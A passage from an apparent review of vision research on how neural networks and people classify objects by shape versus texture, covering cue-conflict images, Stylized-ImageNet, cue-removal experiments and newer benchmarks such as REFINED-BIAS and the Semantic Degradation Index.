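Each test used the same stored photographs in every row, so the differences come from the embeddings. With random weights, a store of more than a million labelled photographs was almost useless. Features learned without any real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet to 37.9%, and they worked better on flowers and birds than features learned from Places.

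The remaining gap seems to be partly about how the networks represent objects. The ViT trained on generated images often gave different parts of one object very different embeddings. For example, it separated the metal body, dial and pointer of a weighing scale, and retrieved an image with similar-looking regions but the wrong label. Networks trained on real photographs learn that such parts belong together. This difference supports the parts-and-objects view, though the evidence comes from a small number of images.

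Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also deleted stored images one at a time. Fewer than 0.6% of these deletions changed the label of any ImageNet test image, even though the system classified every image by comparing it with the stored ones. Most stored images are probably never among the closest neighbours of a test image, or are outvoted when they are. A low influence score for a single training image is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does not compare images with stored examples.

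### People and networks learning new objects

People also see particular examples before they can recognise new ones. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) compared how people and networks learn to do this. They generated unfamiliar three-dimensional objects in three categories, whose members resembled one another but followed no strict rule. Twelve people and six networks pretrained on ImageNet learned the categories from the same 36 images, each shown six times. After each round, they classified 51 new images without feedback.

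By the last round, people were 79.0% accurate on the training images and 75.4% on the new ones. Three older CNNs averaged 92.3% on the training images but only 74.6% on the new ones. Three newer networks, including a ViT, reached 96.3% and 83.1%. The networks therefore learned about as much from each image as people did, contrary to the common belief that networks need far more examples.

Huber and colleagues found that accuracy on new images kept pace with accuracy on training images more closely in people than in networks. Averaged over the rounds in which a learner was still improving, the gap between the two was 0.2 percentage points for people and ranged from 4.8 to 25.6 points for the networks. More accurate networks did not have consistently smaller gaps. Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details specific to the training images and only later features that generalise,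 whereas people learn generalisable features from the start.

That may not contradict Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn common patterns first, because the two experiments measured different things. A network can learn common patterns early while also memorising some of its 36 training images, which would open a gap straight away. People may have had a small gap partly because they saw each image for only 0.3 seconds and had little chance to memorise it. The human result also rests on just seven people, because Huber and colleagues excluded four who showed no clear learning and one who did too well at the start.

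## What networks choose when shape and texture disagree

Young children who learn a name for an unfamiliar object tend to use it for other objects of the same shape, even if these differ in size or texture. The psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described this preference in 1988. In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues reported that CNNs also favour shape, but another group found evidence against this a year later. Ritter's group had compared shape with colour, and a network can prefer shape to colour while preferring texture to shape.

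### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested shape against texture. They chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, car and bottle. For each, they collected ten photographs of objects on a white background for their shapes and three pictures for their textures. An animal's texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

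They combined the pictures by style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image's pixels step by step until the image meets two conditions inside a trained CNN. First, its responses in a deep layer must resemble those to the cat photograph at every position, which preserves the cat's outline and parts. Second, its filters must be active together in the same combinations as for the elephant skin. If Fᵢₚ is the response of filter i at position p, the algorithm measures these combinations as

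Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ · Fⱼₚ

Summing over all positions discards the location of each response, so matching G reproduces the look of elephant skin without the outline of an elephant. The result is a cue-conflict image, which has the shape of one category and the texture of another. A ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of showing a tabby cat. For the cat with elephant skin, its top answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), a lemur called the indri (26.4%) and black swan (9.6%).

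Geirhos and colleagues paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories and made five images per pairing, 1,280 in all. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of them and conflicted in the other 1,200. Ten people saw each image for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and told people there were no right or wrong answers. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 categories onto the 16.

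The shape bias of a person or network is then

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The formula ignores the other images, about 479 of 1,200, for which the network named a third category, so a network can have a high shape bias without recognising many shapes.

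Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 95.9% in people, compared with 42.9% in AlexNet, 31.2% in GoogLeNet, 22.1% in ResNet-50 and 17.2% in VGG-16. The local-feature view predicts this low shape bias in networks. VGG-16, which had the lowest score, also gave answers that closely resembled those of the patch-based BagNet. The size of the preference depends partly on how the images are made. When the researchers instead cut textures to the outline of an object, people still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

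### Training on painted photographs

If texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, training on them does little to make a network learn anything else. To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface style of a painting. They picked the paintings at random from a collection of 79,434, so an image's style is unrelated to its category.

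Repainting more than a million photographs required a faster kind of style transfer, which changes only the average and the spread of each filter's responses:

F′ = σₛ · (F − μ) / σ + μₛ

Here F is a filter's responses to the photograph, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μₛ and σₛ are the corresponding values for the painting. A second network turns the altered responses back into an image.

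Tests with BagNet confirmed that small patches were no longer enough to identify the category in stylised images. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, BagNet's five best guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet test images, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones after training on stylised images. The same change lowered the figure for an unrestricted ResNet-50 only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

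Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so a CNN's design does not prevent it from relying mainly on shape. What the network learned also worked on ordinary photographs, where the correct category was among its top five predictions 82.6% of the time. By the same measure, a network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on stylised ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the stylised network's advantage, because its training started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

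The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-50. Accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction is correct. Corruption error combines the network's errors across 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
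| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Adding stylised images to the ordinary training images made the network more robust, although it had seen none of the 15 corruptions in training. The network in the last row was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and better at locating objects in a separate test (75.1 against 70.7 on a standard score). Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain in robustness to the network's use of shape, which stays fairly stable when noise or snow disrupts texture. They suggested that people cope so well with poor images for the same reason.

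But the second row does not fit that explanation well. The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, and its overall corruption error was no better than the ordinary network's. It did better with noise but worse with most kinds of blur and with changes in brightness.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs favour texture because it is easier to learn. They used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter (the "shape") or the small one (the "texture"). Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large ones with less data and in less time.

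Hermann and colleagues then looked at the usual way of training on ImageNet, which gets more variety from each photograph by cutting out a random region, sometimes as small as 8% of the image, and enlarging it. A region cut from a photograph of a cat may contain plenty of fur but only part of the outline, so fur is the more dependable clue. When they always cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, and it also rose in the three other CNNs they tried. However, accuracy on ImageNet fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50.

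Other changes to the training images had larger effects when combined. Hermann and colleagues randomly distorted the images' colours, blurred them and added noise, reasoning that people see objects in far more varied conditions than photographers usually choose. Combining these changes with larger crops and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2% without any paintings. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 71.1%.

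The training task mattered less. A ResNet-50 first trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. This may be because fur that looks much the same at any angle is little help in judging rotation. A network trained with SimCLR, which teaches it to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably raised shape bias more than the task did.

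Changing the architecture did not remove the preference for texture either. A ResNet-50 that used a form of self-attention in place of convolutions had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of the ordinary version. CORnet-S, a CNN designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar preference in a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs from ImageNet.

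### Shape information that networks leave unused

A network that labels an image "elephant" may still encode the shape of the cat. To find out, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape category of a cue-conflict image from the responses in a late layer. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6%. From ResNet-50, it identified the shape for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%. Accuracy on shape dropped in later layers, so the networks lose some of this information before producing a label.

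In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion. They left a trained CNN's filters unchanged and used stylised images to retrain only the numbers that rescale and shift each filter's output. On 400 cue-conflict images, correct shape answers rose from 63 to 130. The filters had evidently already been detecting useful shape features, but the network had given them little weight.

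Networks can therefore prefer texture even though they contain detectors for curves, wheels and heads. However, a classifier that identifies a cat from a network's responses might rely on a few local contours, such as the ears, so its success does not show that the network represents the cat's whole outline.

### Larger networks and image generators

Some later networks came much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) described ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Its shape bias of 87% was a record for a classifier at the time. But more training data does not guarantee a high shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), a ResNet-50 that had learned from 100 million additional unlabelled photographs had a shape bias of 21%, the same as the standard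 network's.

Image generators scored higher still. Some, including Imagen and Stable Diffusion, learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a caption. To use one as a classifier, researchers add noise to an image and have the generator remove the noise once for each category, with a caption such as "a photo of a cat". They then choose the category whose caption led to the most accurate result. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, a generator of another type. Individual people in the original experiment ranged from 92% to 99%.

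Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, attributed much of Imagen's shape bias to its low-resolution input rather than to learning to produce whole images. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and therefore much of the texture. They did the same to the test images for a large CLIP model, which classifies pictures by comparing them with captions, and then enlarged the images again. The CLIP model's shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the images instead raised it to 96%, the same as people's. Even an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80% on blurred images, with no further training.

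Blurring also made the CLIP model's errors more like people's. Wolff and colleagues measured how often two observers fail on the same images, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. Its accuracy across 17 sets of altered images fell from 78% to 72%, which is also the human average. The researchers point out that the eye and the early visual system filter out fine detail too, especially when an image appears for only 0.2 seconds. Part of the gap between people and networks may therefore exist because networks receive every pixel in full.

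The training objective still seems to matter when everything else stays the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used a type of network that learns to classify images and to judge how probable they are. Its category scores f_y(x) give the probability of each label, p(y|x), as in an ordinary classifier, and also an estimate of the probability of the image itself:

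p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Training maximises

α · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

after rescaling the first term so that the two have comparable influence. With α = 0, the network learns only to classify, and with α = 1 it learns only which images are probable.

Shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues excluded the network with α = 1 because it had never learned to categorise. Their explanation is that a classifier can succeed by using local texture, whereas a network that must assign a high probability to realistic images has to represent how their parts fit together. They also altered cue-conflict images in small steps so that the network assigned them a higher probability. This increased the share of shape answers in networks with α of at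 least 0.3 but had almost no effect in the pure classifier.

This comparison is better evidence about the objective than one between Imagen and CLIP, because the architecture and training data were the same throughout. But it isn't enough to support the original explanation of Imagen's 99% shape bias, since a pure classifier matched people once its images were blurred.

### Vision-language models and the effect of the question

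Many vision-language models connect an image network, often CLIP, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed cue-conflict images to a range of them and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP, an open model. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1%. Among models that could also write short descriptions of the images, average shape bias was slightly higher when they did so (63.9%) than when they chose a category (61.6%).

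Most of these scores are close to the roughly 60% of a CLIP network used on its own, but the language model also affects the answer. The shape bias of the combined models ranged from 9.5 percentage points below to 7.4 points above that of their own image networks, and the combined models often failed on different images from the image networks. In three models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of images. The language model had in effect discarded one of the two categories, although the image network had passed on information about both.

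The wording of the question also affected shape bias. Asking a model to identify "the primary texture" lowered it, while asking for "the primary shape" often changed it little, which suggests that these models use shape by default. Gavrikov and colleagues then used another language model to search for more effective wordings. These shifted InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. Instructions had a similarly limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell only to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and name the texture.

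The preference between shape and texture shifts by more than 20 points depending on the question, so it cannot be a fixed property of the image network. The scores are also old for this field, since GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision both date from 2023. No comparable scores appear to be public for the leading models of 2026.

### Does preferring shape make a network more robust?

Stylised images make texture useless as a clue, and they also expose the network to a much greater variety of surfaces. Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects by training small ResNets on different versions of 20 ImageNet categories. One version contained only edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from the photographs and have neither texture nor painted style. Another contained edge maps given the style of a painting, and a third blended these stylised edge maps with the original photographs. All the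 networks also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged ones.

The table gives the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy across 15 image corruptions. Shape bias is calculated from the cue-conflict answers with the usual formula.

| Training images besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
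|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly less robust. Of the four networks trained on altered images, the most robust had the lowest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles made the networks robust and that the stronger preference for shape was a by-product. They ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs. Ranking by the ratio reverses that order, but robustness does not increase with shape bias on either measure.

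Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The clearest pattern was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary test photographs. Hermann and colleagues, however, compared 16 different architectures and found that the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.66). These results can both be true, because a better architecture may extract more information of every kind, including shape, while training any one architecture to favour shape makes it lose texture information that would have helped.

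On unusual images, the relationship between shape bias and performance depended on the training method. Some of the 48 networks had trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. Among these, networks with a shape bias of around 50% were the best at recognising sketches and other artistic renderings and at resisting new adversarial changes, and those with a higher or lower bias did worse. Among the others, networks with a higher shape bias were somewhat better at recognising sketches and renderings, but no more resistant to image corruption. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that correlations across existing networks can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect.

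Shape helps most with sketches, which have little texture. In other tasks, texture separates the categories. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard CNN with one whose filters spread their weights over a wider area, a change that earlier work had found to favour shape. They trained a new final layer for each task and kept the rest of both networks fixed. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network that makes little use of coat texture loses a feature that distinguishes them.

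## What happens when shape or texture is removed

A network that classifies images by texture when texture and shape conflict may still recognise the object in an ordinary photograph after the texture is removed. Suppose that, in a photograph of a cat, the cat's shape adds 4 to the score for "cat" and its fur adds 5, while no other category scores above 3. If we replace the fur with elephant skin that adds 5 to "elephant", the network classifies the image as an elephant. But if we only smooth the fur away, "cat" still has the highest score, at 4, and the network classifies the image correctly.

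Feature reliance is how much a classifier's accuracy falls when we remove one kind of information from ordinary images, for example by smoothing away an animal's fur. Three research groups have recently tried to overcome the limits of cue-conflict images, and they disagree about standard CNNs. One found that these networks depend mainly on shape, another that they use shape and texture about equally, and a third that they depend more on texture.

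### Objections to cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the original cue-conflict experiment. One is that its texture images contain information besides texture. The "chair texture", for example, was a picture of many chairs, so a boat with this texture contains pieces of chair outlines as well as the chairs' colours. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape.

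They also pointed out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape fills only part of it. A network that adds up evidence across the image therefore gets more evidence for the texture category. Their remaining objection was that people in the human experiments answered by clicking on icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people still favoured shape when told to name the texture, but those people used the same kind of response screen, so the icons could have influenced them too.

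The objection about backgrounds is the easiest to test. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already made the background of the original cue-conflict images white, leaving the texture only on the object. This raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 21% to 66%, with no change to the network. A white background also makes the outline stand out, but shape bias was still 55% with a landscape background.

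Shrinking the object to half its width on the white background raised shape bias further, to 88%. Shrinking it this way reduces the area of texture to a quarter but the length of the outline only to half. The smaller objects were also harder to recognise, and the network named either the shape or the texture category for 57% of the images, down from 66%.

However, networks still leaned towards texture when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with it. Wolff and Wolff attribute this to the silhouettes' lack of internal contours, such as eyes or the edge of a wheel, which style transfer preserves. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) also warned that a fair comparison between people and machines requires attention to every aspect of the test. The networks' original scores therefore depend heavily on how much of each image the texture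 covers.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to suppress one kind of information, rather than using images with conflicting cues, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, disrupts global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape, such as the contours of a face or a wheel. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

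To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces the value I(p) of each pixel with a weighted average of the values around it:

I′(p) = Σ_q w(p, q) · I(q) / Σ_q w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / 2σ_c²)

A neighbouring pixel q has a large weight only if it is close to p and similar in colour. Burgert and colleagues set σ_c to 170, so a neighbour whose colour differs by 17 levels keeps 99.5% of the weight it would have if the colours matched, while one that differs by 340 keeps only 14%. Averaging with these weights smooths small variations within the fur but preserves a sharp edge between the cat and the sofa.

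The experiment used 16 everyday categories with 50 images each. Twenty people saw each image in only one of its versions, for 0.2 seconds, and then chose from a written list of categories, which avoided the problem with icons. They could also answer "not clear". The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept after each change.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
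|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The 6-by-6 shuffle also hurt people's performance most, though much less than it hurt the standard ResNet-50's. CLIP came closest to people on both shape measures and on texture, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from captions.

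The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. But the modern recipe includes pasting rectangles from one training image into another, which may have made the network more tolerant of sharp breaks in an image without changing how it uses shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between their alterations and those used in training could have affected the results.

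The choice of images may also have mattered. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Such photographs probably contain several strong clues, so a network can lose one and still classify the image correctly. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, networks kept on average 62% of their accuracy when texture was suppressed and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Choosing among 1,000 categories is also harder, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But the order was the same, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls.

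The same architecture can also come to rely on different features depending on the kind of image it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical images, removing colour usually harmed performance substantially. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above.

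### Why shuffling does so much harm

Shuffling an image's tiles could lower the accuracy even of a network that ignores how its patches are arranged, if the tiles are so small that most patches cross a boundary. BagNet, which adds up evidence from separate patches, can use patches 33 pixels wide. In a 6-by-6 shuffle the tiles are 37 pixels wide, so a patch of that size fits inside one tile in only 25 of 1,369 possible positions, or about 2%. In all other positions it contains pieces of unrelated tiles. A drop in accuracy after this shuffle is therefore not enough to show that a network uses more than small patches.

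The 3-by-3 shuffle leaves many more patches intact, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. The two results suggest that this network depends much more on contours and parts a few dozen pixels across than on how those parts fit together. This is evidence against the claim that CNNs mainly use texture, but not against the broader view that they classify images by local features.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only these lines onto unshuffled images. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, scored 91% and 35%. The lines interrupt some contours, so part of their effect comes from disrupting shape. Still, some of ResNet-50's apparent reliance on local shape may be sensitivity to unfamiliar edges.

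The percentages also depend on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%. When they instead took the network's most probable category as its answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, up from 28%, and 84% with texture suppressed, up from 80%.

### Recognising shape or texture alone

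Removing a cue shows whether a network needs it, but not what the network could recognise from that cue alone. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what networks could recognise from each cue, using images that contain mostly shape or mostly texture.

They first checked how well people could recognise both cues in the original cue-conflict images. When they asked people to name both categories, people were right about 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People also disagreed with one another about the textures. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

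κ = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

Here P is how often two people give the same answer, and P₀ is how often they would do so by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have favoured shape in the original experiment partly because they could not identify many of the textures. Kim and colleagues also found that, across categories, networks' accuracy on textures was related to their accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that the textures still contained some shape information.

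They also criticise how shape bias is scored. A network that names the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. A training method can also raise the score just by making a network worse at recognising texture.

The original scoring also considers only 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", the scoring counts its answer as "cat", because rabbits are not on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet categories, CNNs named the correct shape for only 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the correct texture for 21%, compared with 20% and 30% with the shorter list. For about three-quarters of the images, the networks' best guess among the 1,000 categories matched neither cue.

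The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To make a shape image, software separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

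The benchmark gives each network separate scores for shape and texture:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

N is the number of images, and rᵢ is the position of the correct category when we rank the network's category scores for image i from highest to lowest. The correct category adds 1 to the sum if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth.

A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, even though its shape bias on cue-conflict images was only 22%. BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as we would expect from a network that cannot detect long contours. CNNs whose units could respond to larger regions of the image tended to score higher for shape and lower for texture.

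The separate scores also show changes that the ratio does not. One ResNet-50 trained on strongly altered adversarial images had a shape bias of 74% on cue-conflict images, but its shape sensitivity was only 0.43, lower than the standard network's, and its texture sensitivity was 0.50. A modern training recipe raised shape sensitivity to 0.83 and texture sensitivity to 0.67 but left shape bias almost unchanged at 21%. When Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s that differed only in training, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

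These scores don't measure which features a network relies on. A network may recognise an hourglass from a line drawing and still use other information to classify a photograph of one. ResNet-50's nearly equal scores for shape and texture also depend on the categories, since the benchmark compares drawings of hourglasses with patches of cheetah fur. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, the benchmark no longer detected the effects they expected from training that promotes the use of shape.

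They also used those expected effects to judge other benchmarks. Burgert and colleagues' method did not show an increased preference for shape in networks trained on images designed to promote it. The method could be at fault, or such training could change what a network can recognise without making it depend more on shape in ordinary photographs.

### Comparing removals that do equal damage

A larger drop in accuracy can mean that a network depends more on the missing information, or that the alteration did more damage to the image. Using simple measurements of fine detail and edges, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the original texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. People kept 98% of their accuracy on the filtered images but only 76% on the shuffled ones. The experiment therefore compared a mild removal of texture with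 a severe removal of shape.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that matching these measurements would not make the comparison fair either. Moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply reduces its measured shape similarity to the original, although the object is just as easy to recognise. They instead compare alterations by how much each one blurs the distinctions between categories.

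To do this, they represent each image by a list of numbers z, and calculate how far apart the categories are compared with the spread within each category:

J = S_B / S_W

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖², S_W = Σₖ Σ_{i in k} ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²

Here nₖ is the number of images in category k, μₖ is their average and μ is the average of all images. The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of this separation that an alteration destroys:

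SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

Suppose z is a single number, with two cats at 0 and 2 and two dogs at 8 and 10. The category averages are 1 and 9 and the overall average is 5, so S_B = 64, S_W = 4 and J = 16. If blurring moves the cats to 1 and 3 and the dogs to 7 and 9, S_B falls to 36 and J to 9. The SDI is then 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44.

Jiang and colleagues chose 800 images in the same way as Burgert and colleagues. They suppressed texture with ordinary blur and disrupted shape by smoothly warping the image, which avoids the hard edges that shuffling creates. They varied the strength of both alterations and compared accuracy at similar values of the SDI. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier result.

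The new alterations may explain much of this reversal. Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, even at one representative setting of each, before any matching. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping. Only EfficientNet lost more from warping, keeping 75% with blur and 73% with warping.

Blur removes texture less selectively than a bilateral filter does, because it softens the edges of objects as well as their surfaces. Jiang and colleagues found that blurred images kept only 79% of their original score on one measure of shape and 57% on another, so some of the loss they attribute to texture could come from weakened contours.

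### What the damage index assumes

How well the SDI works depends on the numbers that represent the images. Jiang and colleagues computed these numbers using wavelets, which measure how strongly a region varies at different scales and in different directions. Taking the numbers from a neural network instead might have favoured networks that work in a similar way. The researchers applied the wavelets to the whole image and to progressively smaller regions, then used standard statistical methods to find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories.

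These measurements depend on where each pattern occurs. Warping moves parts of an object to new positions, so it could increase the SDI even when the object remains easy to recognise. A warped image would then be easier to recognise than a blurred one with the same SDI, and even a network that needed shape and texture equally would lose more accuracy from blur.

The index may also reflect accidental details of particular photographs. Jiang and colleagues chose the combinations using the same 800 images they used to measure the original separation, after reducing each image to as many as 512 numbers. With 800 points in 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any random division of the points into two groups. Some of the original separation may therefore be unrelated to what makes a cat look like a cat, and an alteration that destroyed only this part would still raise the SDI. If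 the accidental details are mostly fine, the index would exaggerate the damage from blur, which would partly offset the error from warping.

Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but caution that their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks, images and reference features they used. Researchers could instead choose strengths of blur and warping that reduce human accuracy equally. That would show whether each change reduces networks' accuracy more than people's, though it would define damage by the features that people use.

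### What depends on the method

The three studies do not support a general ranking of shape and texture for CNNs. ResNet-50's performance drops more with shuffled tiles than with a bilateral filter, and more with blur than with warping. On REFINED-BIAS, ResNet-50 recognises shapes and textures about equally well. Anyone who says that a CNN "relies on texture" therefore has to specify the alteration and its strength.

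Results more consistently show that standard CNNs use both shape and texture, and usually still recognise an object in a confidently classified photograph after much of the texture is removed. Colour matters less in such photographs. In both removal experiments, CLIP and other ViTs generally kept more accuracy than standard CNNs. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the five ViTs kept an average of 84% with either blur or warping, while the five CNNs kept 68% with blur and 72% with warping. Both alterations also made the networks' embeddings worse at predicting brain activity recorded while people viewed the original photographs, though less so for the ViTs. However, these networks differ in training as well as architecture, and the modern ResNet-50 came close to the ordinary ViT in Burgert and colleagues' experiment.

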